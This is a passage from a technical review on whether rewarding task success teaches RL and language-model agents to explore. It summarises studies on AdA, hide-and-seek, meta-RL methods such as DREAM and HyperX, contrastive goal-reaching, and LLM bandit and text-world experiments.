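Here $N$ is the number of steps in the last attempt of a block, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\hat v_t$ is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The program ignored errors from earlier attempts because an agent that is still exploring will make poor predictions even if its policy is good. It kept an archive of the 1,000 highest-scoring tasks and trained the agent only on those.

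This curriculum is close to the prediction-error bonus that designers use to make agents curious. But a bonus would reward AdA for being surprised, whereas the curriculum only gives it more practice on tasks where its predictions are poor, so it has no incentive to seek surprise. Somebody still has to design a way to find tasks that the agent can learn from. Training on randomly chosen tasks with the same task reward produced a much weaker agent.

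For AdA's first four billion steps, training also pushed its choices towards those of a teacher, a smaller agent that had already learned in the same way. Without a teacher, the largest network did worse than one less than a tenth of its size. The teacher had also learned from task reward, so it didn't indirectly introduce an exploration bonus.

AdA's learning algorithm itself encouraged some variation. Each update moved the policy towards a target. The target started as a mixture of the current policy, an older version of it and uniformly random choice, and was then shifted towards actions with better expected results. The random part discouraged the policy from settling too early but, like the entropy term in Wang and colleagues' training, did not favour informative actions.

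### The first XLand agents

AdA's predecessors experimented too, but their training included a reward designed to encourage exploration. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained them in the original XLand, which had no production rules, in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. In one test, the agent had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. The solution is to put the purple cube between the other two.

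The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them repeatedly. After about 50 seconds it reached a correct arrangement by chance, looked again and left the cubes alone. It couldn't see its own reward, so it had to judge from the scene whether it had succeeded. Stooke and colleagues suggested that this behavior might be a general fallback for when the agent doesn't know what to do. In another test, the agent threw objects around until one landed where it could serve as a ramp. They suggested that it might have been looking for a hidden ramp, or might simply have learned to move things around when stuck.

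The researchers trained five generations of these agents, with each new generation learning partly by imitating the best agent of the last. For the first two generations, they replaced the ordinary reward with *self reward-play*:

$$r_t^{\text{srp}}=|\,r_t-r_{t-1}\,|$$

The ordinary reward $r_t$ is 1 when the goal is true and 0 when it isn't. Self reward-play rewards the agent for alternately making the goal true and false. Stooke and colleagues introduced it because ordinary reward can discourage an agent from touching anything. The goal may already be true without the agent knowing it, so moving an object could lose the reward.

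Later generations trained on ordinary reward, but they inherited behaviour from agents that had not. When the researchers removed both self reward-play and the automatic choice of tasks from early training, the agents learned nothing useful. The cube-shuffling agent therefore doesn't show that experimentation can emerge from task reward alone. AdA is better evidence because neither it nor its teacher trained on self reward-play or any other shaping reward.

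### Hide-and-seek

Competition can also produce a curriculum, because each side gives the other new problems to solve. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders got a reward of 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move, and neither team got any reward during that time. The only other reward term was a penalty for leaving the arena.

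Six strategies appeared over the course of training:

1. Seekers chased hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to get over the walls.
4. Some 10 million games later, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
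6. Hiders locked every box before building.

The agents got no reward for exploring or for using objects. Each new strategy earned reward because it defeated the other team's previous one. This is training-time exploration rather than learned exploration, and here too the algorithm included a small entropy bonus.

Baker and colleagues compared these agents with others that explored for an intrinsic bonus. One bonus rewarded agents for reaching states they had rarely visited. When the designers defined a state only by the positions of the boxes, the agents moved boxes a great deal. When the definition also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, there were many more ways for a state to be new, and the agents moved boxes much less. A bonus designed for complicated observations did only slightly better. The competing agents learned to move boxes without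 anyone specifying which features of the world were worth exploring.

The researchers compared how far agents and boxes moved, which is an indirect measure of useful interaction and a poor measure of information gathering. They therefore also retrained the agents on five new tasks. Agents from hide-and-seek learned faster and finished with higher scores on three of them, but the differences were small. On the other two, they did slightly worse than agents trained with a bonus or from scratch.

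In one of the three successes, the agent had to lock four boxes in a hidden order that it could discover only by trying. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than agents that had not played hide-and-seek. But they received further training on the task and extra reward for moving towards the next target, so this result is weak evidence that competition had taught them to investigate.

### Later work

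AdA remains stronger evidence of learned exploration than the main projects that followed it. It is difficult to replicate because DeepMind has not released XLand and training AdA took five weeks. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is a free alternative on a two-dimensional grid that runs millions of steps per second. It has millions of ready-made tasks with up to 18 rules, including dead ends. The researchers hid the goal as well as the rules. Their recurrent agents struggled even on the less varied sets of tasks and generalised poorly to new tasks. This fits AdA's results with plain recurrent memory.

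Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetix*, trained an agent on tens of millions of generated 2D physics tasks, from simulated robots to simple video games. The agent could solve new human-designed levels without further training, and after further training it solved some levels that an agent starting from scratch failed to learn. These results show that varied training helps an agent generalise and learn faster. They don't show whether the agent would experiment within a block and remember what it found, because further training changes the network's weights.

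Google DeepMind has since built agents for large virtual worlds on top of its Gemini models. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes one that plays commercial video games through a keyboard and mouse. It learned mostly from recordings of human play, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. It can seek information when a user asks. For example, when a user asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of, the agent walked up to one, read the text on the screen and answered that they were plants containing carbon.

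SIMA 2 also searches when it needs to find something. To find a campfire in a survival game it had never trained on, it looked around, noticed something in the distance and went to check. But human players look around too, and the underlying language model was trained on a lot of text about how people search, so this behaviour, unlike AdA's, can't be attributed to task reward.

Exploration is still one of SIMA 2's weaknesses. On unfamiliar games, the agent failed because it explored poorly, whereas people were more likely to fail because they ran out of time. DeepMind also let SIMA 2 practise in such a game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model set the tasks and another scored videos of the results from 0 to 100. The agent improved steadily on a fixed set of tasks until it passed the success threshold across the whole set. The scoring rules favoured completing the task and penalised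 unnecessary actions. A model that scores each video separately could penalise a detour that reveals something useful only for a later attempt, so this kind of reward may discourage the investigation that an unfamiliar game requires.

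## Why does task reward alone sometimes fail to produce exploration?

An agent may fail to explore even when exploring would earn it more task reward and its training counts the reward from the whole block. This can happen because the agent can't yet use what it discovers, because exploring lowers its reward in the early attempts, or because it almost never finds a reward during training.

### Learning to explore before knowing how to use the result

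Suppose the two-armed bandit from before now allows three pulls. Arm A always pays 0.6. Arm B has a 0.4 chance of being an arm that pays 1 on every pull, and otherwise it pays 0 on every pull. An agent that tests B first and then pulls whichever arm pays more averages 1.92 in total, compared with 1.80 for staying with A.

Now suppose that the agent is still learning. If B turns out to be bad, it goes back to A. If B turns out to be good, it returns to B with probability $q$ on each later pull and otherwise plays A. Testing B then earns

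$$0.4 + 0.4 \times 2\,(0.6 + 0.4q) + 0.6 \times 2 \times 0.6 = 1.60 + 0.32q$$

which beats 1.80 only if $q$ is greater than 0.625. An agent that returns to a good arm half the time averages 1.76 by testing, so training on task reward will teach it to stop testing. Longer blocks are more forgiving. With $T$ pulls the threshold is $1.25/(T-1)$, which is about 0.14 for ten pulls and 0.01 for a hundred.

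While the agent keeps testing B, training raises $q$, as in the earlier ten-pull example. But until $q$ passes the threshold, training also makes the agent less likely to test B. If the agent stops testing B before then, $q$ stops improving.

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) describe a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. A robot chef has no reason to look for ingredients until it can cook with them, and it can't learn to cook until it finds them.

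Liu and colleagues' simplest example shows that the problem can arise even when exploring sacrifices no reward. Each attempt is a single choice among $|A|$ actions. In the first attempt, which earns nothing, one action reveals which task the agent faces and the others reveal nothing. In the second, one action earns 1, and the task determines which. An agent trained like RL² values each first action by the reward it expects afterwards. Early in training, it hasn't learned how to use the information, so it assigns the informative action little value. Under an ε-greedy rule, it then takes that action only about once in every $|A|/\varepsilon$ blocks of two attempts, so it learns to use the information very slowly. Liu and colleagues proved that their method, DREAM, needs fewer samples by a factor that grows as $|A|^H|M|$, where $H$ is the length of an attempt and $|M|$ is the number of tasks.

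They then tested larger tasks in which the agent had one attempt to explore and one to exploit. One comparison method was E-RL², a version of RL² that ignores the reward from exploratory attempts.

- On a grid with four coloured buses, each bus led close to a different possible goal, and the routes changed from task to task. In one version, a map revealed all the routes. After a million training steps, E-RL² used neither the buses nor the map. It walked to the goal and earned no more than an agent that never explored.
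- In a kitchen with three fridges, the agent had to find out which ingredient each one held. E-RL² checked the fridges only some of the time, and its returns were 3.8 times lower than DREAM's.
- In a 3D room, a sign behind a barrier gave the colour of the object to collect. The right object earned 1 and a wrong one −1. DREAM was the only method that learned to read the sign. The methods trained end to end on task reward learned to stay away from all the objects and scored close to 0.

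In the 3D room, an agent that guesses among three colours loses a third of a point on average, so its best policy is to avoid every object if it can't read the sign. But an agent that does this never learns that the sign is useful. E-RL² sacrificed no reward by exploring in any of these tasks, so it failed because it hadn't learned how to use the information. The results are averages of only three training runs.

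### When early attempts have to lose reward

The problem is worse when exploring also means giving up immediate reward. Norman and Clune, in *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2024), describe cases where exploring raises total reward only if the agent reliably exploits what it finds. An untrained agent can't do that, so exploring lowers its total reward. Training then teaches it to avoid exploring, and without exploring it can't learn to exploit.

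Norman and Clune's bandit has ten arms, and the agent gets 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The average rewards of the other nine come from a bell curve centred on 0, so a typical one is worse than the first arm, but the best of the nine is usually much better. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the first arm, for a total reward of exactly 50. Norman and Clune then changed the first arm's reward to 0. Any given policy would get at least as much reward before this change as after it, yet RL² did twice as well after it.

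In the treasure rooms, the agent moves blindly around a nine-by-nine grid containing eight objects. Each object is worth between −4 and 2, with all values equally likely. The average object is worth −1, and a third of them are worth having, at an average of 1. Visiting a new object and then returning to it $n$ times if it is good therefore earns

$$-1 + \tfrac{1}{3}n$$

so exploring pays only if the agent can make more than three return visits. It has ten attempts, so after exploring in the first it must exploit correctly more than a third of the time. In an easier version every object is worth between 0 and 2, and exploring pays immediately.

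The third task, Ray Maze, gives the agent a first-person view of a random maze with three goals. Each goal has a 30% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth −1, and the agent can trigger only one per attempt. With four attempts, perfect play earns at most 0.64.

The table gives average total reward. First-Explore is Norman and Clune's own method, which trains separate policies for exploring and exploiting. HyperX is VariBAD with exploration bonuses during training.

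| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, first arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Bandit, first arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Treasure rooms, −4 to 2, ten attempts | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure rooms, 0 to 2, six attempts | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the harder treasure rooms, RL² and VariBAD learned almost immediately to stay still. In Ray Maze, they spun in place. Neither longer training nor milder treasure rooms helped. Even when exploring became worthwhile after little more than one return visit, the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with 4.4 for First-Explore.

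First-Explore uses a different network and training algorithm from the other methods, so its lead doesn't by itself show why the others did worse. Better evidence comes from RL², which did well on the bandit once exploring no longer meant giving up a sure reward.

Wang and colleagues' network did learn to give up reward for information in the eleven-armed task, but it didn't have to use that information reliably to benefit. With their discount factor of 0.8, consulting the informative arm earns as much reward as guessing randomly among the other arms if the network follows the clue about 10% of the time. To beat a one-by-one search for the target, it has to follow the clue about 35% of the time. The easy-to-read coding of the clue, which Kuo and colleagues left out, probably helped the network reach that rate.

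Norman and Clune suspect that AdA would also struggle with tasks that require an early sacrifice, since it always seemed to maximise the reward of the current attempt.

### When training almost never meets a reward

Training can also fail because the agent never receives the reward that exploring could lead to. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced HyperX, shows this with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that must discover whether to run forwards or backwards. It receives reward for speed in the right direction only when it is more than five units from its starting point. Within that distance, it receives only a small penalty for effort. The best plan is to run one way until the reward shows whether that direction is right, and turn round if it isn't.

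RL², VariBAD and four other methods scored between −1.1 and −0.1, while HyperX scored 819.6. An agent that received the correct Bayesian belief about the task at every step, but no exploration bonus, scored −3.0, so poor memory or inference can't explain the failure. The agent had too little chance during training to learn that running far in one direction could earn reward.

An agent can also settle for a small reward and never find a larger one. In a three-room gridworld, reaching a goal worth 1 unlocks a goal worth 10, which in turn unlocks one worth 100. The agent earns a goal's reward for as long as it stays there. VariBAD found the first goal and stayed on it. With a bonus for visiting new positions, it found the second and stayed there. Only HyperX found the third goal, which is back in the middle room, where positions no longer counted as new.

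Another task combines rare reward with an early loss. A treasure lies somewhere on a circle around a mountain, and the agent can see it only from the top. Each step up the mountain carries a slightly larger penalty than a step around the circle, but an agent that climbs and then goes straight to the treasure gets more total reward. In all ten training runs, VariBAD learned to walk around the circle and HyperX learned to climb.

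Rare reward doesn't always cause failure, however. The outcome depends on how often the agent's early, clumsy behaviour happens to earn a reward. On simulated robot-arm tasks that rewarded only success, VariBAD learned to reach a target or push an object every time without a bonus. On a harder task, picking up an object and placing it somewhere, the agent learned anything in only one run in 20, with or without HyperX's bonuses.

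### How much do the repairs engineer?

Designers can make training easier with longer blocks, a curriculum, or an objective such as ReMax that sustains variation. The four methods below intervene more directly.

HyperX keeps a single policy and adds two bonuses to its reward:

$$r_t + \lambda_h\, r^{\text{hyper}}_t + \lambda_e\, r^{\text{error}}_t$$

The first bonus rewards unfamiliar combinations of state and belief. In the gridworld, the middle room counts as new again once the agent has found the second goal, because its belief has changed. The second bonus rewards visiting places where the model that infers the task still makes poor predictions. It is included because the beliefs, and therefore their novelty, mean little early in training. On HalfCheetah, the agent scored 462 with only the first bonus and −0.7 with only the second. The bonuses' weights, $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_e$, shrink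 during training.

*MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. The exploring policy receives a bonus for gaining information about which task it is in. To calculate the bonus, two networks are trained to predict the next state and reward, one from the agent's experience and the other from the true identity of the task. The bonus is the first network's error minus the second's. If knowing the task would improve the prediction, the agent still has something to learn there. Neither network can predict pure noise, so their errors are about equal and the bonus is close to zero. In a noisy region of one test world, the second network's average error was 1.312, while the average bonus was −0.006.

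MetaCURE's exploring policy also earns a share of the task reward. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information bonus, performance fell sharply.

DREAM is more selective about what it pays for. It first trains an exploiting policy that receives a compressed code $z$ for the task's identity, with a penalty on how much information the code carries. Details that don't help to earn reward, such as the colour of the walls, drop out of the code. The exploring policy then earns

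$$r^{\text{exp}}_t = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log\frac{q(z \mid \tau_{t+1})}{q(z \mid \tau_t)}\right] - c$$

where $\tau_t$ is everything it has observed so far in the exploratory attempt, $q$ is a network's estimate of the code from those observations, and $c$ is a small charge for each step. An action earns more if it makes the right code easier to work out. Since the exploiting policy gets the code directly during training, it can learn to use information before the exploring policy has learned to find any, which solves the chicken-and-egg problem. The compression matters when a task contains distractions. In one version of the bus world, some grey buses never helped the agent reach a goal, and DREAM without the penalty wasted its exploratory attempt riding them.

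First-Explore trains an exploring policy and an exploiting policy without a bonus for novelty or information. The exploring policy learns to repeat the kind of attempt after which the exploiting policy beat its previous best score. Poor results during the exploratory attempt itself don't count against it. After training, First-Explore tests different numbers of exploratory attempts and keeps the number that gives the highest total reward.

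| Method | What the exploring policy learns from | Uses the task's identity in training? | What settles how much to explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperX | Task reward and two shrinking bonuses | No | The trained policy |
| MetaCURE | Information gained and some task reward | Yes | A fixed schedule |
| DREAM | Information gained about useful features | Yes | A fixed schedule |
| First-Explore | Task reward in the exploiting attempt that follows | No | A search after training |

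Judged only by its rewards, First-Explore is closest to task reward alone. It is good evidence that an agent can learn *how* to explore from the reward that exploring makes possible. But the exploring policy never has to weigh that reward against the reward lost while exploring, because the designers removed that loss from its training. Norman and Clune point out that a chef robot trained this way might try out dangerous mistakes, because penalties have little effect on its exploring policy. The exploring policy is also trained only to help the next exploiting attempt, so it doesn't learn to explore in ways that would make later exploration easier.

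HyperX involves more reward engineering but keeps the agent simpler. As in RL², a single policy still has to decide when to give up reward for information.

### Does a bonus still count if it fades away?

On HalfCheetah, even an agent with perfect beliefs failed without a bonus, so task reward was not enough to get exploration started. This need for a bonus counts against the claim that task reward produced the exploration.

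HyperX rewards the agent for reaching new beliefs, which is very close to rewarding it for learning something. If the finished agent seeks information, the designers rewarded a version of that behaviour directly. Many systems arguably get similar help, but it can be less specific. Wang and colleagues used an entropy term, which favours all actions equally, and they also reduced it to zero.

Fading out the bonus can still test whether task reward *sustains* exploration. In the harder treasure rooms, HyperX explored while its bonus was large but gradually stopped as the bonus shrank, ending up nearly motionless. On HalfCheetah and the treasure mountain, it was still exploring at the end of training. Task reward therefore seems able to maintain exploration in some tasks where it couldn't start it, while eliminating exploration in others. A stronger test would continue training long after the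 bonus reached zero, so that any exploration not sustained by task reward had time to disappear.

MetaCURE and DREAM can't provide this evidence because their exploration policies receive information rewards throughout training, and those same policies explore in new tasks.

### A single goal and no reward

*A Single Goal is All You Need* describes an agent that starts exploring without frequent rewards or a bonus, although the results so far suggest that an agent needs one or the other. The agent receives one observation of a goal state, such as a block in the correct bin, and has to learn to reach it. Random behaviour hardly ever does. In each of three robot-arm tasks, a random policy ran for 75 million steps, or 600,000 attempts, without success. It also never succeeded in 40 million steps in a spiral maze.

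On average, the agent first succeeded after 3,197 attempts at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving a block between bins, 15,895 at inserting a peg into a hole and 11,724 at the maze. Well before its first success, the robot arm had learned to move to different places, then nudge the object, then pick it up. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over.

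The method is *contrastive reinforcement learning*. One network turns a state and action into a list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns a possible future state into a list, $\psi(s_f)$. Training uses the agent's own recorded attempts. It takes a state and action, a state $s^+$ that really did come later in the same attempt, and a batch of states that mixes $s^+$ with unrelated ones. It then adjusts the networks to increase

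$$\log \frac{e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s^+)}}{\sum_j e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_j)}}$$

so that the true later state stands out from the others. The product $\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s_f)$ becomes an estimate of how likely the action is to lead to $s_f$, relative to how common $s_f$ is overall. The policy learns to choose actions with a high product for a given goal, with an entropy term to keep it varied.

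Even a failed attempt contains states that followed other states, so the agent always has something to learn from. The HalfCheetah agents, by contrast, got almost no useful signal near the starting point. The researchers' only change to the existing algorithm was to have the agent pursue the hard goal every time it collected data, instead of a mixture of easier and harder goals.

They ran several controls to find out why this worked:

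- *Easier goals.* Agents that practised on a human-designed range of goals did considerably worse.
- *Other algorithms.* Four alternatives given the same single goal rarely reached it, except for one that succeeded in the maze. They included a standard method with a detailed, hand-written reward for making progress.
- *Overfitting.* The policy might have done well simply because it specialised in one goal. But the method trains the policy on many goals even though it collects data for only one, and training it on the hard goal alone made it worse.
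- *Separate representations.* Replacing the two lists of numbers with one network that scored state, action and goal together made exploration much less effective.

The researchers also counted how many different positions the object had visited. The count grew more slowly once the agent could reach the goal reliably. They concluded that the representations were important but could not explain how the representations drove exploration.

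### Why pursuing one goal leads to exploration

Bastankhah and colleagues later worked out much of the mechanism. They proved that, if training aligns each action's representation with those of the states that follow, the policy is maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \psi(s_t)^\top \psi(g)\right]$$

where $g$ is the goal, so a state's resemblance to the goal acts as its reward. At the start of training, all states have similar representations, so everywhere looks like the goal. The training objective improves only when the networks tell states apart. Whatever the visited states have in common doesn't help with that, including their resemblance to the goal, and training gradually removes it. Unvisited places keep their resemblance and attract the agent next.

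This resembles the classic method R-MAX, which assumes that every unfamiliar state pays the maximum reward until the agent has checked. Here, though, the optimism follows from how the representations start out and how training changes them, rather than from deliberate design.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested this explanation by editing the representations. When they made a patch of one room look like the goal, the agent often detoured through it, even in attempts where it reached the real goal. When they gave another room the opposite of the goal's representation, the agent avoided it and found a way round. They also replaced the representations with a table of one similarity score for each pair of states. The agent then needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal and ended with a low success rate. The exploration therefore depends on compact representations, in which learning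 about one state changes the representations of others. The proof that resemblance fades assumes an idealised starting point and representations of fixed length, which the original algorithm did not have, but the researchers saw the same pattern in less idealised experiments.

This result is an exception to the rule that training needs an occasional success or an added bonus, but it is limited to tasks where the designer can show the agent the state it should reach. The exploration happens during training, and the agent has no immediate reward to give up, so the result isn't evidence about the trap that Norman and Clune describe.

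It also isn't clear that the agent seeks information at all. When Bastankhah and colleagues moved it close to the goal partway through training, it went to the nearest region that resembled the goal, even if the goal itself was closer. The agent explores because it keeps heading for places that look like the goal and, after each failure, somewhere else looks more like the goal to it. An agent that valued information for its usefulness would instead explore because it was unsure where the goal was.

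## Does training for task success make language-model agents explore?

Training for task success increases exploration in some experiments and reduces it in others. Unlike small networks trained from scratch, language models are trained on many accounts of people searching, testing and experimenting before they receive any task reward. An experiment therefore has to separate the effects of the reward from those of the earlier training.

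Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with no special training for the task. The models played bandits described in words, with the results of earlier pulls in the prompt. In the main version, the best of five arms gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with one prompt, which included a hint to explore, a summary of each arm's results and an instruction to reason step by step. Without the summary, it failed. In more than 60% of its 500-pull games with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best arm after some point, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a *suffix failure*. These models are long out of date, but later studies still measure suffix failures.

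### Two bandit studies that seem to disagree

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters in games of 50 pulls. Before training, the smallest model tried only four of ten arms on average, and the larger two about 6.5. All three tried hardly any new arms after the first ten pulls. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, regardless of its reward.

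The largest model mostly avoided that habit but often failed to act on its own correct reasoning. The researchers told it to calculate each arm's score under UCB, the rule that favours rarely tried arms, and then pull the arm with the highest score. It identified the right arm in its written reasoning 87% of the time. When it did, it pulled that arm only 21% of the time and usually chose the best-looking arm among those it had already tried.

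Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models on the reward from the game. The models wrote out their reasoning before each pull, and training raised the probability of reasoning and pulls that led to more reward. It also credited early pulls with the reward from later ones. The only addition to the task reward was a penalty for answers that didn't name a valid arm.

After 30,000 updates, the smallest model's coverage had risen by 12 percentage points, to about half of the ten arms, and the model lost less reward compared with perfect play. After 10,000 updates, though, its coverage was lower than at the start. This could be because the model had to learn to use the results of its pulls before trying new arms could increase its reward, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

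After training on task reward alone, the model still explored too little. Adding a bonus of 1 for trying a new arm during training raised coverage from about 50% to 70% and reduced the reward the model lost. The biggest improvement came from making the models try every arm once at the start. With this change, the 27-billion-parameter model performed nearly as well as UCB without any training on bandits, so it could use the information well enough once it had it.

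In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that training makes models greedier, which appears to be the opposite result. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on five-armed bandits with noisy rewards and gave them a summary of each arm's results. One group learned from the ordinary reward, and a second learned from a "strategic" reward that removed the noise by using the chosen arm's true average. A third group earned a reward whenever their choice matched UCB's, and a fourth copied worked examples of UCB.

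The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model over 64 games of 300 pulls. The last column counts games in which the player never chose the best arm from pull 150 onwards.

| Player | Average reward | Best-looking arm chosen, first 50 pulls | Games with a suffix failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 49% | 0 |
| Trained on ordinary reward | 1.01 | 78% | 3 |
| Trained on strategic reward | 1.01 | 84% | 4 |
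| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85% | 6 |
| Trained on UCB examples | 1.05 | 84% | 4 |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 83% | 3 |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 90% | 16 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that trained models are more likely to abandon exploration too early. The evidence is weak for the model trained on ordinary task reward, which failed in three games, the same number as UCB, compared with 16 for the greedy rule. The untrained model had no failures, but it passed over the best-looking arm about half the time and earned much less. The ε-greedy rule also had no failures, because it never stops making random choices.

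The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. The smallest Gemma model repeated itself at first, and task reward led it to try more arms. The Qwen model at first chose too erratically, and task reward led it to settle sooner. Both changes improved the models' play. Average reward alone would not have revealed these changes, since the greedy rule earned as much as the model trained on ordinary reward but got stuck five times as often.

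The clearest case of premature exploitation comes from the model rewarded for matching UCB. Its written reasoning nearly always used a formula close to UCB's but with one change:

$$\text{UCB: } Q_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a}} \qquad\quad \text{the model: } Q_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\log (N_a+1)}{N_a}}$$

Here $Q_a$ is an arm's average reward so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the player has pulled it, $t$ counts all pulls and $C$ is a constant, which the study set to 0.5. Suppose the better of two arms averages only 0.2 over its first two pulls, while the other averages a steady 0.8. Under UCB, the better arm's score rises as $t$ grows, and the player returns to it after about 70 pulls. Under the model's formula, the better arm's score stays at 0.57 and the player never returns to it.

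The model could earn most of its reward this way because, late in a game, UCB nearly always pulls the best-looking arm. This failure therefore came from rewarding imitation, not from task reward. Smaller models, however, struggled to learn from task reward. The 3-billion-parameter model failed to improve even with the less noisy strategic reward, although it could learn from UCB's choices.

### Coverage of an unfamiliar world

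A bandit has only a handful of arms to try. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, used three text-based worlds with much more to find: household chores in ALFWorld, simple science experiments in ScienceWorld and crafting from hidden recipes in TextCraft. For each setting they made a list of checkpoints, taken from the program that runs the world. A checkpoint is a place the agent can visit, an object it can examine or an action that works there, such as opening a particular drawer. Their measure, *Exploration Checkpoint Coverage*, is the share that the agent finds:

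$$\text{ECC}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \in \tau]$$

$M$ is the number of checkpoints, $\tau$ is the record of the agent's actions and observations, and each term is 1 if the agent found checkpoint $c_i$ and 0 otherwise. A program checks this by matching text, so scoring doesn't require a model.

To measure coverage, the researchers gave each agent up to 100 steps and no task. They prompted it to explore systematically and let it stop whenever it judged that it had finished. They tested two small Qwen models before and after training on task success. During training, a model attempted a task eight times, earning 1 for success and 0 for failure, and updates favoured attempts that scored above the group's average. Average task success rose from 24.9% to 68.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.4% to 73.9% for Qwen3-4B, but coverage fell. The table gives coverage as a percentage,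 with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3 (36.8) | 32.1 (63.4) | 15.2 (50.8) | 22.2 |
| – after task training | 11.2 (11.8) | 15.4 (7.4) | 11.3 (8.7) | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5 (19.2) | 29.3 (87.8) | 20.6 (21.9) | 28.5 |
| – after task training | 32.8 (35.5) | 12.9 (43.4) | 10.8 (14.5) | 18.8 |
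| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 (22.5) | 33.7 (97.5) | 22.1 (65.9) | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.3 (24.8) | 38.7 (50.8) | 57.6 (31.4) | 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8 (61.9) | 89.3 (97.8) | 82.5 (97.3) | 89.5 |

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the information was useful by having each explorer summarize what it had found and adding the summary to the untrained Qwen3-4B's prompt when it attempted tasks. Claude's summaries raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 2.0, while the small models' summaries all lowered it slightly. After task training, Qwen2.5-7B's summaries lowered it slightly more and Qwen3-4B's slightly less, so the fall in coverage did not consistently make the information worse.

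### Adding a reward for coverage

The researchers next trained models on coverage itself. In the mixed version, one attempt in six had no task and earned its ECC score as the reward. They tested the resulting agents on tasks with and without a chance to explore first. These are average success rates across the three worlds, in per cent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, straight to the task | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, straight to the task | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
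|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Task only | 68.4 | 67.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Coverage only | 39.0 | 43.1 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Task and coverage | 70.9 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

A chance to explore first helped models trained on coverage and slightly hurt those trained only on tasks. In ALFWorld, the agent with mixed training also covered more than the task-only agent at every step limit the researchers tried. In one bedroom, the mixed-training agent took 49 steps and found 87% of the checkpoints. The task-only agent stopped on its first step and found none, then wrote a summary saying that it still needed to explore.

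Exploring first raised success by only about two points, even though the agent was not penalized for the exploratory steps. Much of the benefit of coverage training appeared even when the agent went straight to the task. Rewarding Qwen3-4B only for coverage roughly doubled its task success. The model may have learned during training which commands work in these worlds, which would help it whether or not it explored a new room.

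### What the fall in coverage shows

Much of the fall came from agents stopping early. In ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B found about half as much after task training as before, but it also took only about a ninth as many steps. Stopping early can't explain every case, because Qwen3-4B took nearly twice as many steps in ALFWorld after task training and still found slightly less.

Stopping early is also reasonable for an agent that seeks information only to earn task reward, because the prompt mentioned no later task in which it could use what it found. The test shows that task training made these models worse at following an instruction to explore for its own sake, but it does not show whether they would look for something that a task required.

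Task training also gave the models little reason to learn to explore first. Each attempt earned reward only for its own success, so a discovery could not earn reward by helping a later attempt. The models practised in the same three kinds of world used in the test, so they may have had less left to discover about how those worlds worked.

Altered versions of ALFWorld provide better evidence of harm. The researchers moved objects, changed what an action required or added misleading objects, so agents needed new information to finish their tasks. The task-only agent's success rate fell substantially, while the rate for the agent with mixed training fell less, especially if that agent could explore first. In failed attempts at the ordinary tasks, 63.4% of the task-only agent's actions were repeats, compared with 24.9% for the agent with mixed training.

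Claude Opus 4.5's score shows that a language model can explore a new world thoroughly without training on this particular coverage reward, but Anthropic has not published enough about the model's training to tell whether the behaviour came from task reward, imitating text, some reward for thoroughness or following instructions better. Both models that Ye and colleagues trained were small, and a larger model might respond to task reward differently.

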